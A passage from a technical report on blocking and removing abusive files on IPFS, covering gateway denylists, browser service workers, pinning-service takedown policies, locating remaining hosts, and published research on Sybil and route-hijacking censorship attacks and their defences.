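Everything measured in 2024 depended on a server between the visitor and the IPFS node. In 2026 Shipyard's redirect to inbrowser.link removed that server from the path for people who opened an IPFS link in their browser's address bar. The old servers continued for the time being to handle images embedded in other websites and requests from non-browser programs. Shipyard told the owners of those websites and programs to move elsewhere and announced further limits on how many requests it would accept.

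The replacement is a service worker, a small program that a website installs in the visitor's browser and that then handles the browser's requests to that site. According to the README that IPFS publishes for it, the version of spring 2026 worked roughly as follows when someone opened a link:

1. The browser contacted the CID's own subdomain at inbrowser.link and received the program.
2. The program asked a lookup service, delegated-ipfs.dev, which nodes offered the CID.
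3. It connected to those nodes directly, downloaded the blocks, checked their hashes and assembled the page.
4. If it couldn't reach any of the nodes, it asked a server called trustless-gateway.link to relay the blocks.

The fallback server in the last step applied Bad Bits, but the program itself did not. Its README lists no denylist among its features, and its developers had been looking for a way to add one. A file listed in Bad Bits could therefore still reach the visitor in the third step if a node sent it. The fallback servers, the only part of this route known to have applied the list, have now closed as well.

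Direct retrieval also changes who has to agree to a block. When a victim opened the fake timetable page through ipfs.io, the gateway's operator was a third party with no interest in keeping the page online. With the service worker, the victim's browser may connect straight to the fraudster's own node. According to Kubo's documentation, each node's operator decides whether to use a denylist, so a block on that node would depend on the fraudster, who has no reason to agree to it.

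Adding Bad Bits to the program would have been feasible. The full list takes up about 30 MB, too much to send to every visitor, so the developers considered storing only a short fingerprint of each entry. For 500,000 entries this would need less than 3 MB. The disadvantage is that a harmless CID can occasionally have the same fingerprint as a listed one. In one version of the design, a harmless CID would have to slip past a first filter, with a chance of 1 in 256, and then match a 32-bit fingerprint, with a chance of 1 in 2³². The two together give 1 in 2⁴⁰. At 614 million requests a day, roughly the load on the public gateways at the time, the calculation is:

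expected wrong refusals in a year = 614,000,000 × 365 ÷ 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.2

The chance of at least one wrong refusal in a year is about 18%. Lengthening the fingerprint to 40 bits would reduce the chance to less than 0.1% and add about half a megabyte.

A check of this kind would run on the visitor's own machine, so a visitor who wanted a blocked file could choose not to use it. That matters little for phishing, because victims would want the protection. For pirated books or terrorist manuals, the check would stop only people who made little effort to get them.

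Pages already stored in the browser are also harder to block, because the program can show them again without an internet connection. Its developers had included a timer that eventually disabled the program and cut off access to everything it had stored. One argument for the timer was that it would remove pages added to a denylist after they were stored. But the timer did not run while the browser was offline, and it also cut off access to lawful pages, so the developers discussed dropping it.

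Two operators on this route could still block a file. Browsers treat each subdomain as a separate website, so a visitor who opens a CID for the first time has to load the program from that CID's subdomain. The operator of inbrowser.link could return an error there for every listed CID. The operator of the lookup service could refuse to name the nodes that offer the file. Together, these measures could stop most victims of a phishing link from loading the page, but neither would affect a browser that already had the page or a person who used a different copy of the program.

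### Which of the 2024 results still apply

The near-perfect score of Protocol Labs' gateways no longer applies, since both closed in September 2026. The figure for content-delivery companies went out of date earlier. Cloudflare (2024) announced in May of that year that it would redirect its gateway's visitors to ipfs.io and dweb.link, and that its own addresses would stop working on 14 August. Those visitors moved from a group of gateways that blocked about 18% of Bad Bits to two that blocked nearly all of it. For the next two years, the list probably protected a larger share of gateway users than the study's averages suggest. That protection ended when visitors moved to the browser program.

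Another 105 of the 431 gateways were short-lived ones that customers had set up through Infura, which withdrew from IPFS in August 2026. Because so many of the tested gateways are gone, the percentages no longer describe what a visitor is likely to encounter.

The findings on delay are less outdated. Most of the 713 days passed before anyone sent a complaint, and moving retrieval into the browser does not help publishers or fraud victims notice a file sooner. It may lengthen the delay, because someone who finds an abusive page no longer has an obvious gateway operator to write to.

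The criticism of warning lists also still applies, and a mistake now does more harm. When hundreds of gateways were running, a browser warning on an entire domain inconvenienced that gateway's users, whereas a warning on all of inbrowser.link would cut off every page that people open through it. Each CID there has its own subdomain, so Google and the anti-phishing services can block a single page without blocking the rest. Because the program does not include Bad Bits, their lists may be the only remaining protection for people who click a phishing link.

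## How pinning services remove files

When a browser fetches a page directly from the node that stores it, no gateway operator can refuse the request. Anyone who wants the fake timetable page removed then has to ask whoever runs that node. A fraudster who runs the node himself will ignore the complaint. But he has to keep the machine switched on, and anyone can look up its network address, so he has good reason to have a pinning service serve the page instead. The service controls the disks that hold its copy and can delete it.

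### Finding the host and writing to it

An indexer lookup for the page's CID returns the identity and network address of each node that has announced it. Large pinning services announce their files under identities that outsiders can recognise. Karapapas, Pittaras and colleagues used these identities to collect the CIDs that three services announced in a single day (*Hello, won't you tell me your name?*, 2025).

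The link in the fraudster's text message may also identify the host. Pinata, one of the best-known pinning services, sells dedicated gateways, each with a web address reserved for one customer. According to Ober's *Beyond the Public Commons*, the address normally includes a Pinata domain, but customers can use their own instead. In that case the complainant has to rely on the lookup. If the link and the lookup identify different companies, it makes sense to write to both, since one may be delivering a page that the other stores.

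Identifying one host can help remove many files. In October 2023, the Decentralized Data Compliance Working Group, which is behind the draft on blocklists, heard that two nodes had supplied 32% of the Bad Bits files that researchers could fetch. The researchers were still tracing the nodes' operators.

A useful report contains the CID, the full link, the time the complainant saw the page and a description of the abuse. IPFSHost's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) asks for these details. Copyright notices need more, including a signature and a statement under penalty of perjury. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), Pinner passes the complainant's name, contact details and claim to the customer who posted the file, so a private person may prefer to give a business address.

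### From review to deletion

Pinning services keep a lot of discretion over whether and when to remove content. Filebase's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2019) allows the company to investigate abuse and remove content but doesn't oblige it to do either. Lighthouse's *Terms and Conditions* (2025) allow staff to remove or disable anything they reasonably believe breaks the law or the terms. Neither company sets a deadline. Pinner commits to reviewing every report and acting "expeditiously" on proper copyright notices, but it doesn't specify a number of days.

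Suppose the fake timetable page is on Pinata and a reviewer there decides to remove it. Jordan explains in *What Does Unpinning a File Mean* that the unpinned file joins a queue for garbage collection, and gateways may continue to serve it in the meantime. Once garbage collection has run, Pinata's nodes no longer have the file. Pinata keeps a metadata record of it, according to Jordan's *How To Remove Files on Pinata*, so investigators may still be able to learn something about the upload after the page is gone. Both articles are for customers deleting their own files, but a removal by staff presumably goes through the same queue.

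Pins belong to accounts, which can complicate removal. Pinata's *Deleting Files* describes how customers delete a file by an internal ID, but a complaint normally gives only the CID. If two customers have uploaded the same page, staff need to find and remove both entries, because one remaining pin protects the blocks from garbage collection.

Deleting a file from the nodes may still leave a copy in a gateway's cache. To measure how long such copies last, Karapapas and colleagues put 20 small test files on their own node, had five gateways fetch four files each, and then disconnected the node so that the gateways held the only copies. They requested each file again at a set interval of 1, 6, 12 or 24 hours for more than three days. Two gateways dropped the files shortly after 16 hours, and the other three kept them for the whole test.

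The complainant should therefore ask the host to unpin the page, block it at the gateway and clear the gateway's cache. Occasional checks of the result are also better than frequent ones. Most gateways in the study ran software that, according to the researchers, discards the least recently requested content first, so frequent checks can keep a cached page from expiring.

After removing a file, a pinning service may also suspend the customer's account, because a fraudster with one phishing page probably has others. IPFSHost may suspend a customer's whole workspace and preserve evidence for legal requests. Hippius' *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers IPFS pinning and other storage, also provides for account suspension and referral to the police. Pinner closes the accounts of customers who receive three or more valid copyright notices within 12 months, counting only notices that led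 it to remove something.

Switching off a customer's dedicated gateway is a weaker measure than unpinning, because the files stay pinned. A complainant told that the gateway "has been disabled" may still need to ask whether the company has also removed the pins.

Copyright removals can also be temporary. A customer who believes Pinner removed a file by mistake can send a counter-notice, which Pinner forwards to the complainant. Pinner then restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant has gone to court.

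### What each company can delete

| Service | What it can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pinata | Unpin the file and delete it from its own nodes | Copies that other people have pinned, and Pinata's metadata record |
| Filebase | Remove, modify or disable content, suspend accounts, give customer details to the police | Copies outside its own service |
| Lighthouse | Remove or disable content, suspend access immediately for abuse | Copies on Filecoin, other IPFS nodes and caches |
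| Pinner | Scan public uploads, unpin files, close accounts, report illegal material | Copies on other IPFS nodes, and encrypted fragments for hours to days |
| IPFSHost | Remove pins, disable gateways, suspend workspaces | Copies on cooperating storage nodes and public gateways |

Pinner is the only company in the table that promises to check files before anyone complains. It compares each public upload with databases of known illegal material, unpins anything that matches and reports it to the authorities. The scan can only find files that someone has already confirmed as illegal, so it will miss a new phishing page and will probably miss an altered copy of a listed file.

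Lighthouse is harder to assess because it stores customers' files on Filecoin as well as IPFS. If it unpins a file, Filecoin storage providers may still hold copies on machines that Lighthouse does not control. The company advertises "permanent" storage, but its terms define the word as a design aim that depends on other networks, economics and the customer's compliance. A complainant can ignore the advertising and ask Lighthouse which storage providers hold the file.

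Besides IPFS pinning, Pinner offers private storage on Sia, another decentralised network. The customer's device encrypts each file before upload, so Pinner can't scan it. Sia then splits the encrypted file among independent hosts. To show Pinner what a shared file contains, a complainant has to supply the share link, which includes the decryption key. Pinner can then block access to the file through its service, and the hosts erase the fragments over the following hours or days.

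### How little the services knew about their customers

Removing a page achieves less if the fraudster can open another account and upload it again. In December 2024 and January 2025, Karapapas and colleagues tried to sign up at five services without giving a real identity.

Pinata and Fleek accepted the first disposable email address the researchers tried, and Filebase accepted one after four attempts. 4EVERLAND asked only for a cryptocurrency wallet, which the researchers created without an email address. Web3.Storage had the strictest check, requiring a payment account before any upload, even on its free plan. The researchers could also upload files while hiding their network address.

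They then tested whether the services filtered content. They wrote a harmless program that behaved enough like malware for several antivirus scanners to flag it, and made a separate version for each service so that each version had its own CID. They also uploaded WannaCry, ransomware from 2017 that nearly every scanner recognises. The services accepted the files, and public gateways delivered them immediately.

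This is good evidence that the tested services did not scan uploads for malware at the time. The study did not test removal, so it provides little evidence of how they handle complaints. A company that does not check uploads may still delete a phishing page within an hour of a report, but nobody seems to have measured how long pinning services take.

To look for real abuse, the researchers recorded the CIDs that three services announced to the cid.contact indexer over 24 hours: 1,124,780 from Pinata, 718,578 from Filebase and 339,684 from Fleek. Of these almost 2.2 million CIDs, five matched entries in Bad Bits, or about one in 440,000. One of the five came from all three services, and another two came from two services each. The researchers managed to download three of the matching files: a script from a Bank of America phishing scam, a fake login page for a Korean webmail service and an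 image of unclear purpose.

Karapapas and colleagues regard the overlap between services as a strong sign of organised abuse. They may be right, since a fraudster with the same page on three services loses little when one removes it. But five files are a small sample, and unrelated criminals using the same ready-made phishing kit would also produce identical files with identical CIDs.

The matches show only that services were still offering a few files that the maintainers of the Bad Bits list had already judged abusive. The small number isn't reassuring, because the list contains only files that someone has already reported, often long after they first appeared. It would hardly ever have included a page uploaded hours earlier.

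Pinata's part in this is a little surprising because, according to notes from May 2023, the Decentralized Data Compliance working group understood that Pinata used Bad Bits. Perhaps Pinata applied the list only at its gateway and not to pinned files. Checking every new pin against the list would require few resources, and Karapapas and colleagues recommend it, along with scanning for malware and rejecting disposable email addresses.

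### Hosts that sell storage without an account

Some hosts have dropped the account altogether and charge for each request. They use x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, which takes its name from the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required". Base's *Pay for services with x402* describes the exchange:

1. A program sends an ordinary web request, for example to pin a file.
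2. The server replies with code 402, a price and the currency it accepts.
3. The program signs a payment from its cryptocurrency wallet and sends the request again with the signature attached.

The server or a payment processor checks the signature and collects the money, and the host pins the file. No person has to fill in a form or approve the purchase, which makes the method attractive for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks largely on their own.

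Taiko's *Tack*, from the blockchain project Taiko, is a pinning service built for such customers, with "no signup" and no access keys. Tack's *Storage for agents* lists an agent's long-term memory and code among the things to keep there. The price depends on size and time:

price in dollars = size in GB × 0.10 × number of months

The minimum charge is a tenth of a cent and the maximum is $50. Customers can choose any term from 1 to 24 months and upload up to 100 MB per request. At $0.10 per gigabyte per month, storing 100 MB for two years costs about 23 cents. Storing the one-megabyte timetable for the same term would cost about a quarter of a cent.

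Pinata experimented with the same idea soon after Coinbase released the protocol. Steve's *Pay to Pin on IPFS with x402* describes a Pinata server that sold 12 months of pinning at the same monthly rate, without requiring an account, and attached the payer's wallet address to each upload. Pinata's current x402 product instead lets customers with paid accounts charge others for access to private files.

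Hosts that charge per request, such as Tack, can still unpin any file, whoever paid for it. Per-request payment mainly limits their ability to contact customers or ban them. A host that has only a wallet address can't tell the uploader about a complaint or invite a counter-notice. It can refuse payments from that wallet, but the customer can create another for free, so a rule against repeat infringers catches only people who keep using the same wallet.

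The loss is smaller than it appears, because the researchers easily opened email accounts at Pinata and Fleek. Pinner also accepts cryptocurrency without checking identity, though it requires an email address. A wallet can help an investigator more than a throwaway email address, because payments on a public blockchain leave a permanent record. A host that labels uploads by wallet, as Pinata's server did, can also find everything one payer stored. If the money came from an exchange that checks its customers' identities, a court may be able to obtain the payer's name.

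Payment processors can refuse some customers before they reach the host. Coinbase's CDP Facilitator handles x402 payments for sellers and declines any that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses. It has processed more than 100 million transactions, worth $28 million in total. The screening covers the source of the money but not the file, so a fraudster with a wallet that hasn't been flagged would pass.

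Prepayment also changes when a neglected file disappears. If a Pinner customer's card fails, the company allows at least ten business days to fix the problem, may then suspend the account, and deletes the data after another 30 days. A Tack customer has already paid for the whole term, so the pin lasts until it expires unless Tack's operators intervene. But Tack's pins don't renew automatically, so a file loses its pin within two years unless someone pays again, even if no one reports it.

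### What happened when whole services closed

In 2026 several hosts stopped serving any of their customers' files. Infura ended access on 15 August, Storacha wound down its service during the spring and summer, and Fleek also closed. These closures are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when a major host refuses a very large number of files at once. Karapapas and colleagues' results for Fleek and Web3.Storage, Storacha's predecessor, now describe services that no longer operate.

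Before it closed, Infura had stopped issuing access keys, and only keys in use in late 2024 still worked, according to MetaMask's *How to pin IPFS files on Infura*. Its last customers had therefore used it for some time, and some may have forgotten what they stored.

Infura had already stopped taking uploads on 3 August. On the final day it switched off its customers' dedicated gateways and its API, the interface their programs used to reach the service. Filecoin's *Infura's IPFS Service is Shutting Down August 15, 2026* (2026) explains how customers could save their files beforehand. A rescue program copied each file block by block, compared every block with its CID and saved the result in an archive that any IPFS node can import. The archive preserved the original division into blocks, so the CIDs stayed the same. Downloading the files and adding them to IPFS again might have changed their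 CIDs.

The same guide, which advertises Filecoin's own storage, warns that a block Infura stopped serving "can't be recovered afterwards". That is true only if nobody else had a copy.

When a gateway link stops working, the file may still be retrievable by CID, may survive only offline, or may be lost. Suppose a project that sells digital art tokens had 100 images on Infura, each with a link through Infura's gateway, and on 15 August all 100 links stop working. If the project had moved 60 images to another host and collectors had pinned another 20, those 80 are still retrievable by CID. Ten more may be in a rescue archive on someone's laptop, where no one else can fetch them until the owner puts them on a node. The last ten are lost. Counting dead links would put the loss at 100% instead of 10%.

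Links are especially hard to repair in digital art because many projects wrote a gateway's full address into their tokens' blockchain records. Ober notes that nobody can edit those records, but an app that displays the art can extract the CID and send it to a different gateway. A test for lost files has to do the same and then look for a node that will supply every block.

There seems to be no published count of how many of Infura's files survived. A forum post cites a census in which about 2% of token art hosted on IPFS was broken, but the post's author sells a related product, and the figure is of little use without knowing how the census treated dead gateway links. It would also be weak evidence about abusive files, since the owners of token art have a financial reason to keep it online.

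Sources disagree on when Storacha's w3s.link gateway closed. Octopin's *Compared honestly*, a sales page from a rival host, gave the date as 31 May, but ProbeLab recorded the shutdown on 22 August. The gateway may have stayed up past its announced date. Octopin also reported that Storacha was moving its data to Filecoin Pin, a service that stores IPFS files with Filecoin providers, so the files may have survived the gateway's shutdown.

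Some of the affected customers had never chosen Storacha. As the company behind NFT.Storage was winding down, it handed management of its older storage product to Storacha and its newer one to Lighthouse (NFT.Storage, 2025). Complaints about a file uploaded to NFT.Storage in 2022 might therefore have had to go to three different companies over four years.

The closures are an imperfect guide to deliberate removal because Infura's customers had warning and competitors were eager to help them leave. Filebase's *Infura IPFS Is Shutting Down* offered a tool that imported customers' pinned CIDs, so customers didn't have to move each one by hand. A host that removes a phishing page has no reason to give the fraudster time to export it, so a targeted removal should leave fewer surviving copies than an announced closure. In both cases, though, a file's survival probably depends on whether anyone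 else cares enough to keep a copy. A library's volunteers have reason to keep a pirated textbook, but possibly no one will want the fake timetable page once the fraud is over.

Bulk transfers can also force complainants to start over. If a customer imported everything from Infura, any abusive file that Infura had not yet removed would have been imported too, under the same CID. A complaint pending at Infura in July would have been useless by September, and the complainant would have had to look up the CID again, find the new host and file a new complaint. The receiving company could prevent some of this by checking each imported CID against Bad Bits before pinning the file.

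## Which IPFS nodes still serve a file after gateways and pinning services refuse it

After a gateway has blocked the fake timetable page and a pinning service has deleted it, any other node with a copy can still serve it. That node's operator could apply a denylist, but Sokoto and colleagues found in early 2024 that few operators did. Checking whether the page is still retrievable requires finding the nodes that have it and testing each one.

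### Looking for the remaining hosts

A thorough check has four steps:

1. Look up the page's CID in the DHT and collect every provider record.
2. Look it up in the indexer as well, because some records exist only there.
3. Ask connected nodes for the page over Bitswap, which can reveal copies that have no provider record.
4. Request the page from every node found in the first three steps.

An ordinary DHT lookup often ends too early to find every node hosting a file. Kubo stops searching once it has ten provider records, as de Moura Netto, Cholez and Ignat explain in *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT* (2025). Ten are plenty for a download, but the file may have more hosts. Sridhar, Ascigil and colleagues also found, in *Content Censorship in the InterPlanetary File System* (2023), that repeated lookups for the same CID did not always reach the same 20 nodes,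 so an investigator should search more than once.

Researchers have used wider searches. Matter and Tran (2025), in *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System*, queried the 30 nodes closest to each CID, in case new nodes had joined since the host last published its record. Sokoto and colleagues crawled the whole DHT, worked out which nodes should hold the records for each CID, and queried those nodes directly. Crawls that Ramirez, Díaz-Aranda and colleagues ran for *An Alternative to Crawlers* (2026) took less than seven minutes on average.

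The Bitswap step is less reliable because a node can query only the nodes it is connected to. Matter and Tran ran one node with no limit on its connections and four with the normal limit. For 107 of 3,000 CIDs, one of the four limited nodes found a cached copy that the unlimited node had missed.

Downloading a file to test whether a node serves it can also turn the investigator's own node into a host. By default, a node that downloads a file offers it to others for 12 to 48 hours, depending on its version and settings. Sokoto and colleagues set their node not to share what it downloaded, and they deleted each file after classifying it. An investigator who may not lawfully download a file can use Bitswap to ask whether a node has a block without requesting the block, though a node that has the root block may not have the whole file.

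### Reading the results

Provider records in the DHT expire after 48 hours unless the host renews them, which Kubo does every 22 hours, according to de Moura Netto and colleagues. Suppose a host renews its record for the fake page at 8 a.m. on Monday and says it deleted the page an hour later. Even if it did, lookups may still return that host until 8 a.m. on Wednesday. If they still return it on Thursday, its software has announced the page again since the reported deletion, so the copy is probably still there.

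Indexer records do not expire after a fixed time. Sokoto and colleagues tracked 304,495 CIDs on the Bad Bits denylist in the cid.contact indexer from October 2023 to late January 2024, and only 11 disappeared. Many of the remaining records were probably out of date, because hosts must have deleted or lost far more than 11 of the files in almost four months.

Even a fresh record may not lead to a node that outsiders can reach. In November 2023, 49.7% of the hosts of Bad Bits files gave only private addresses, which a home or office router assigns to the devices behind it and which work only inside that local network. Another 20.5% had no address in their records, and the researchers couldn't find one in the DHT. Misconfigured or outdated software may explain the private addresses. A host that gives only private addresses can still send files to nodes that it has contacted itself.

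Some records give the address of a relay, a node that helps two others connect when a router blocks incoming connections. According to Sokoto and colleagues, relays pass on control messages but not files. Asking a relay's operator to delete the file is therefore pointless, and the relay's location doesn't show where the host is.

| Result of the check | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A node sends every block | The page is retrievable | Report it to the node's operator or hosting company |
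| A node found through the DHT does not send the page | It deleted the page or went offline recently, or is temporarily unreachable | Test again after 48 hours |
| A node found only through the indexer does not send the page | The record may be months old | See whether the node also has a record in the DHT |
| The record has a private address or none | Outsiders can't reach the node with this record alone | Search the DHT for a current address |
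| No record turns up | No host is announcing the page, or the lookup failed | Ask connected nodes, and repeat the search from another node |

### A few large hosts and many small ones

Sokoto and colleagues counted 10,668 nodes that offered at least one Bad Bits file in November 2023. Together they offered 376,201 files. More than 99% of the nodes in the DHT, and about 70% of those in the indexer, offered ten or fewer. One node in the DHT advertised more than 19% of the whole list, and one in the indexer advertised more than 63%.

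Because so few nodes offered so much of the material, the researchers called the hosting "relatively fragile" and thought that a small number of takedowns could remove a lot of it. But fewer than 0.1% of the files had only one host during the study, and by the end most files in the indexer had between five and ten. The researchers therefore judged hosting to be far less fragile than they would have from the small number of nodes alone.

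If every record were accurate, the second conclusion would be right. Of 376,201 files, 0.1% is about 376, so shutting down the largest host would have left nearly all of its files available elsewhere. However, the number of hosts per file is probably too high, for several reasons:

- The growing number of hosts per file in the indexer may partly reflect old records piling up.
- The count covers the whole study period. Three readers who each kept a book for a day in different weeks count as three hosts, even if no two of them had it at the same time.
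- The researchers counted node identities, and one operator can run many nodes. A single takedown order could remove several "hosts" at once.

Many hosts came and went during the month. Sokoto and colleagues mention that one to three nodes made up about 0.1% of the hosts in the DHT at any given time, which implies about 1,000 to 3,000 hosts at once, compared with 10,668 over the month. One listed CID had records from more than 91% of all the nodes they observed. It is more likely to be a very common object, such as an empty folder, than a pirated book that so many strangers chose to keep.

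The evidence for concentration also has weaknesses, since the 63% figure comes from the indexer and shows only which files nodes advertise, not whether they hold them. The Decentralized Data Compliance Working Group's figure of 32% for two nodes is better evidence because it counts files that researchers had fetched.

Closing a few large hosts would therefore probably have sharply cut the dependable supply of these files, but there is no good estimate of how many files would have disappeared. To make one, researchers would have to request each file from all its recorded hosts on the same day and count the hosts that delivered it.

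### How quickly listed files disappeared

From 1 November 2023 to 12 January 2024, Sokoto and colleagues also tracked how long hosts kept offering each file in the DHT. Half of the files had no host left after about two days. They suspected that ordinary turnover, rather than takedowns, was the cause.

This figure covers only the 180,523 files that both appeared and disappeared during the study. Another 118,428, including the longest-lasting files, were already on offer at the start or still on offer at the end. The data show that half of the first group, or roughly 30% of all 298,951 files in the DHT, lasted two days or less. The typical lifetime of a listed file could be much longer.

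A provider record also lasts two days unless it is renewed. If a reader's node announces a book once and then goes offline, its record remains for 48 hours, even if the node had the book for only ten minutes. A node that stops announcing a book looks the same in these data, although it may still have its copy. Expiring records may therefore explain part of the two-day pattern.

Nodes offered phishing pages for longer than other files, which is surprising because frauds are usually short-lived. This may be because fraudsters often used pinning services, whose nodes are always on and renew their records automatically. The fake timetable page may therefore still be available after two days.

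### Shadow libraries and their volunteers

Most hosts have no particular reason to keep a file that they happened to download. Shadow libraries do. Sokoto and colleagues describe several that moved to IPFS:

- The Free Library project announced that it was running on IPFS.
- Anna's Archive, which indexes several shadow libraries, put the contents of Z-Library on IPFS after a takedown of Z-Library.
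- Nexus, which distributes papers and books through bots on the messaging service Telegram, released its index and data on IPFS.

Nexus later added a search page, the Standard Template Construct, which readers reach through an IPNS name. Because the catalogue is now on IPFS along with the books, readers can still find the CIDs if an ordinary website is taken down.

Each large release brought a burst of new CIDs that later appeared on Bad Bits, and the reviewers had to handle the resulting notices. The copyrighted documents on the list were in 41 languages, though 84% were in English and 12.4% in German.

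A complaint to a shadow library is unlikely to succeed, because distributing the books is its purpose. Each reader who downloads a book with an IPFS node also becomes a temporary host, which helps keep popular textbooks available. An obscure monograph may depend entirely on the library's own nodes and on volunteers who have pinned it. The nodes that advertised such large shares of Bad Bits probably belonged to shadow libraries or their supporters, since most of the list consists of books and papers, but the study doesn't identify the operators.

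Publishers can still complain to the company that rents out a library's server. The Netherlands and the United States, which both have large hosting industries, ranked highest when Sokoto and colleagues weighted hosts by the number of listed files they offered. Readers in the Netherlands requested only half as many different listed files as hosts there provided, so much of that supply served people elsewhere. A hosting company that shuts down a library's server removes one large source, but readers' old links work again if the library moves the same files to another company.

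The latest measurements of these collections date from January 2024. The libraries may since have moved some or all of them to other networks.

### A smaller network, mostly on rented servers

The number of nodes that could host a refused file seems to have fallen. Crawls in 2022 found about 17,000 reachable nodes. Matter and Tran counted 16,107 in July 2025, while Ramirez and colleagues found an average of 8,166 across 360 crawls in April 2026. The drop may be smaller than it looks because Matter and Tran combined crawls from two days, while Ramirez and colleagues left out any node whose list of neighbours they could not read in full. Both counts came before Infura and the ipfs.io gateway closed later in 2026.

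Many of these nodes run on rented servers. Matter and Tran cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that a few cloud companies host more than 75% of IPFS nodes. According to Ramirez and colleagues, the main companies include Hetzner, Amazon, DigitalOcean, Vultr, Contabo and OVH. Matter and Tran also examined 3,000 CIDs that IPFS users were requesting in July 2025 and found that most of the files were each hosted in fewer than five separately run networks.

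Complainants can write to the cloud company, which can identify its customer and switch off the server even if the customer ignores complaints. But crawls count only nodes that store records for the DHT, and nodes behind home routers usually don't. The share of hosts on rented servers is therefore probably lower than the crawls suggest. A file that has disappeared from every cloud server may still be on someone's home computer.

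Ramirez and colleagues also tested a cheaper way to track this dependence. Instead of crawling the whole DHT, they read the neighbour lists of ten nodes. Nodes choose their neighbours by position in the number space, which has nothing to do with who owns the server, so a company's share of the neighbours is a good estimate of its share of the network:

estimated share = neighbours at the company ÷ all neighbours

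If ten nodes list 1,700 neighbours between them and 340 of those are at one company, the company's estimated share of the network is 20%. In a network of 8,166 nodes, that would be about 1,630 nodes. In simulations based on the April crawls, the typical error with ten lists was less than 10% of the true share, though estimates for small companies were less accurate. The method does not show which nodes have a particular file.

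### Research on making lookups fail

If somebody interferes with lookups, a file can seem to have disappeared while its hosts are still online. In 2023 Sridhar and colleagues showed that an outsider could do this to any chosen CID. The outsider runs fake (Sybil) nodes placed closer to the CID in the DHT than genuine nodes. Hosts then send their provider records to the fake nodes, which discard them, and people looking for the file get no useful answer.

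The researchers tested the attack on the live network with files they published themselves. About 30% of lookups failed immediately, and the attack took full effect after 48 hours, once the last genuine records expired. It needed one rented computer and cost a few dollars, so a skilled individual could do it as easily as a government or a publisher.

The attack deletes nothing and works only while the fake nodes are running. Even then, the indexer can still return records, and nodes connected to a host can get the file over Bitswap. The attack is therefore a weak way to remove abusive material. It is also dangerous, because someone could use it to hide a newspaper's archive for the same few dollars.

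Fake nodes could also make unrelated files harder to find if they mishandled those files' records, since a node stores records for every CID near its position. With 8,166 nodes and each record stored on 20 of them, the average node holds records for about 0.24% of all CIDs in the DHT (20 ÷ 8,166). In the experiments, the fake nodes treated everything except the test files normally.

The defence that Sridhar and colleagues proposed uses the same arithmetic. Genuine nodes have random positions, so the 20 closest to any CID should be spread over about 0.24% of the number space. If they are packed much more tightly, the software flags some as likely fakes. It then publishes and looks up records across the whole area that should contain 20 genuine nodes, because an attacker can add nodes there but can't remove the genuine ones. With the researchers' preferred settings, the software missed 0.81%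 of attacks and raised a false alarm in 4.4% of normal cases. When it detected an attack, the lookups succeeded.

In 2025 de Moura Netto and colleagues defeated this defence with fake nodes that avoided detection and returned false records. After about ten days, roughly 80% of lookups were failing. In their own solution, which doesn't try to detect attacks, hosts always send records to every node within a calculated distance, and searchers follow several separate paths so that one group of fake nodes can't end the whole search. All 25 test lookups succeeded, a promising result from a small trial.

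### What developers have fixed

Sridhar and colleagues told Protocol Labs about the flaw in June 2021 and expected the next release of the DHT software to include their defence. In December 2024 a reviewer for the vulnerability database of Go (2024), the language Kubo is written in, could not find an obvious fix and listed all versions as affected. De Moura Netto and colleagues reported in May 2025 that the official version of Kubo still had no protection. Kubo lost its dedicated maintainers in September 2026, so any later fix would depend on volunteers.

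INCIBE's *CVE-2023-26248* (2024), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as medium severity and lists IPFS versions up to 0.18.1 as affected. De Moura Netto and colleagues found version 0.33.0 unprotected, so the entry could mislead operators into thinking that versions after 0.18.1 are safe.

Developers fixed an older weakness that let an attacker surround one node with fake neighbours and cut it off from the network. Since version 0.7, the main IPFS program has favoured long-standing connections and limited how many neighbours can come from the same range of IP addresses. These changes protect a node's list of neighbours but not the records of which nodes hold a file.

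If an investigator finds no records for a file, someone may be interfering with the lookup. ProbeLab's *Can libp2p punch through NATs?* includes charts of how many nodes occupy each part of the DHT's number space. An unusually crowded region around the file's CID is a reason to try the indexer and Bitswap before reporting that the file is gone.

### Interference by internet providers and governments

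Network operators can stop a file from reaching people without interfering with the DHT. The internet consists of about 77,000 separately run networks, which exchange information about which addresses they can reach. An operator can drop traffic that already passes through its network. It can also attract traffic meant for someone else's addresses by falsely announcing that it has the best route to them, which is known as route hijacking.

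Matter and Tran simulated both methods against the hosts of their 3,000 CIDs, using the 100 best-connected networks as possible attackers. Dropping passing traffic cut off fewer than 20% of the requesting nodes for most files. Hijacking let the best-placed network block more than 57% of requesting nodes for three quarters of the files. Only 0.5% to 8% of the files, depending on the sample, could be blocked for every requesting node.

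The paper describes these results as an upper limit, because other operators would soon notice false routes and stop trusting the network that announced them. The simulation also gave every requesting node the same weight, whether it was a hobbyist's computer or a gateway with millions of users.

Large internet providers and governments are the most likely to have the control over a network that the attack requires. An attacker could set up a new network for a few thousand dollars, but it would often attract less traffic if it were poorly connected. Hijacking only 62 address ranges was enough for about 70% of the maximum effect.

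Matter and Tran do not estimate the harm to bystanders, but it could be serious. Networks usually ignore announcements for blocks of fewer than 256 IPv4 addresses. If all 62 ranges were IPv4, hijacking them would therefore divert traffic for at least 62 × 256 = 15,872 addresses. Many would belong to cloud customers with no connection to IPFS, whose websites could become unreachable.

Owners of IP addresses can already register which network may announce them, and other networks can reject announcements that don't match. This stops some hijacks, but an attacker can forge the origin of a route, and many owners register their addresses too loosely. Extra copies also protect a file, whether it belongs to a public archive or a shadow library. In the simulation, spreading a file over about 80 nodes reduced the share of requesting nodes that an attacker could block to about 20%.

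Governments have so far had the simpler option of blocking gateways. During the 2017 Catalan independence referendum, the Spanish government blocked the domain gateway.ipfs.io because a voting app used IPFS to get around earlier blocks. According to Matter and Tran, it did not try to block IPFS itself.

A government that controls every route out of the country could also order internet providers to block known hosts. IPFS has no built-in protection against this, though people could still use a service that carries their traffic abroad. IPFS nodes encrypt their connections, so a provider can't pick out requests for the fake timetable page. It has to block the host's address, which also cuts off every other file and website there. It also has to find and block the hosts of any new copies readers have made.

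## How Filecoin storage providers refuse or drop data

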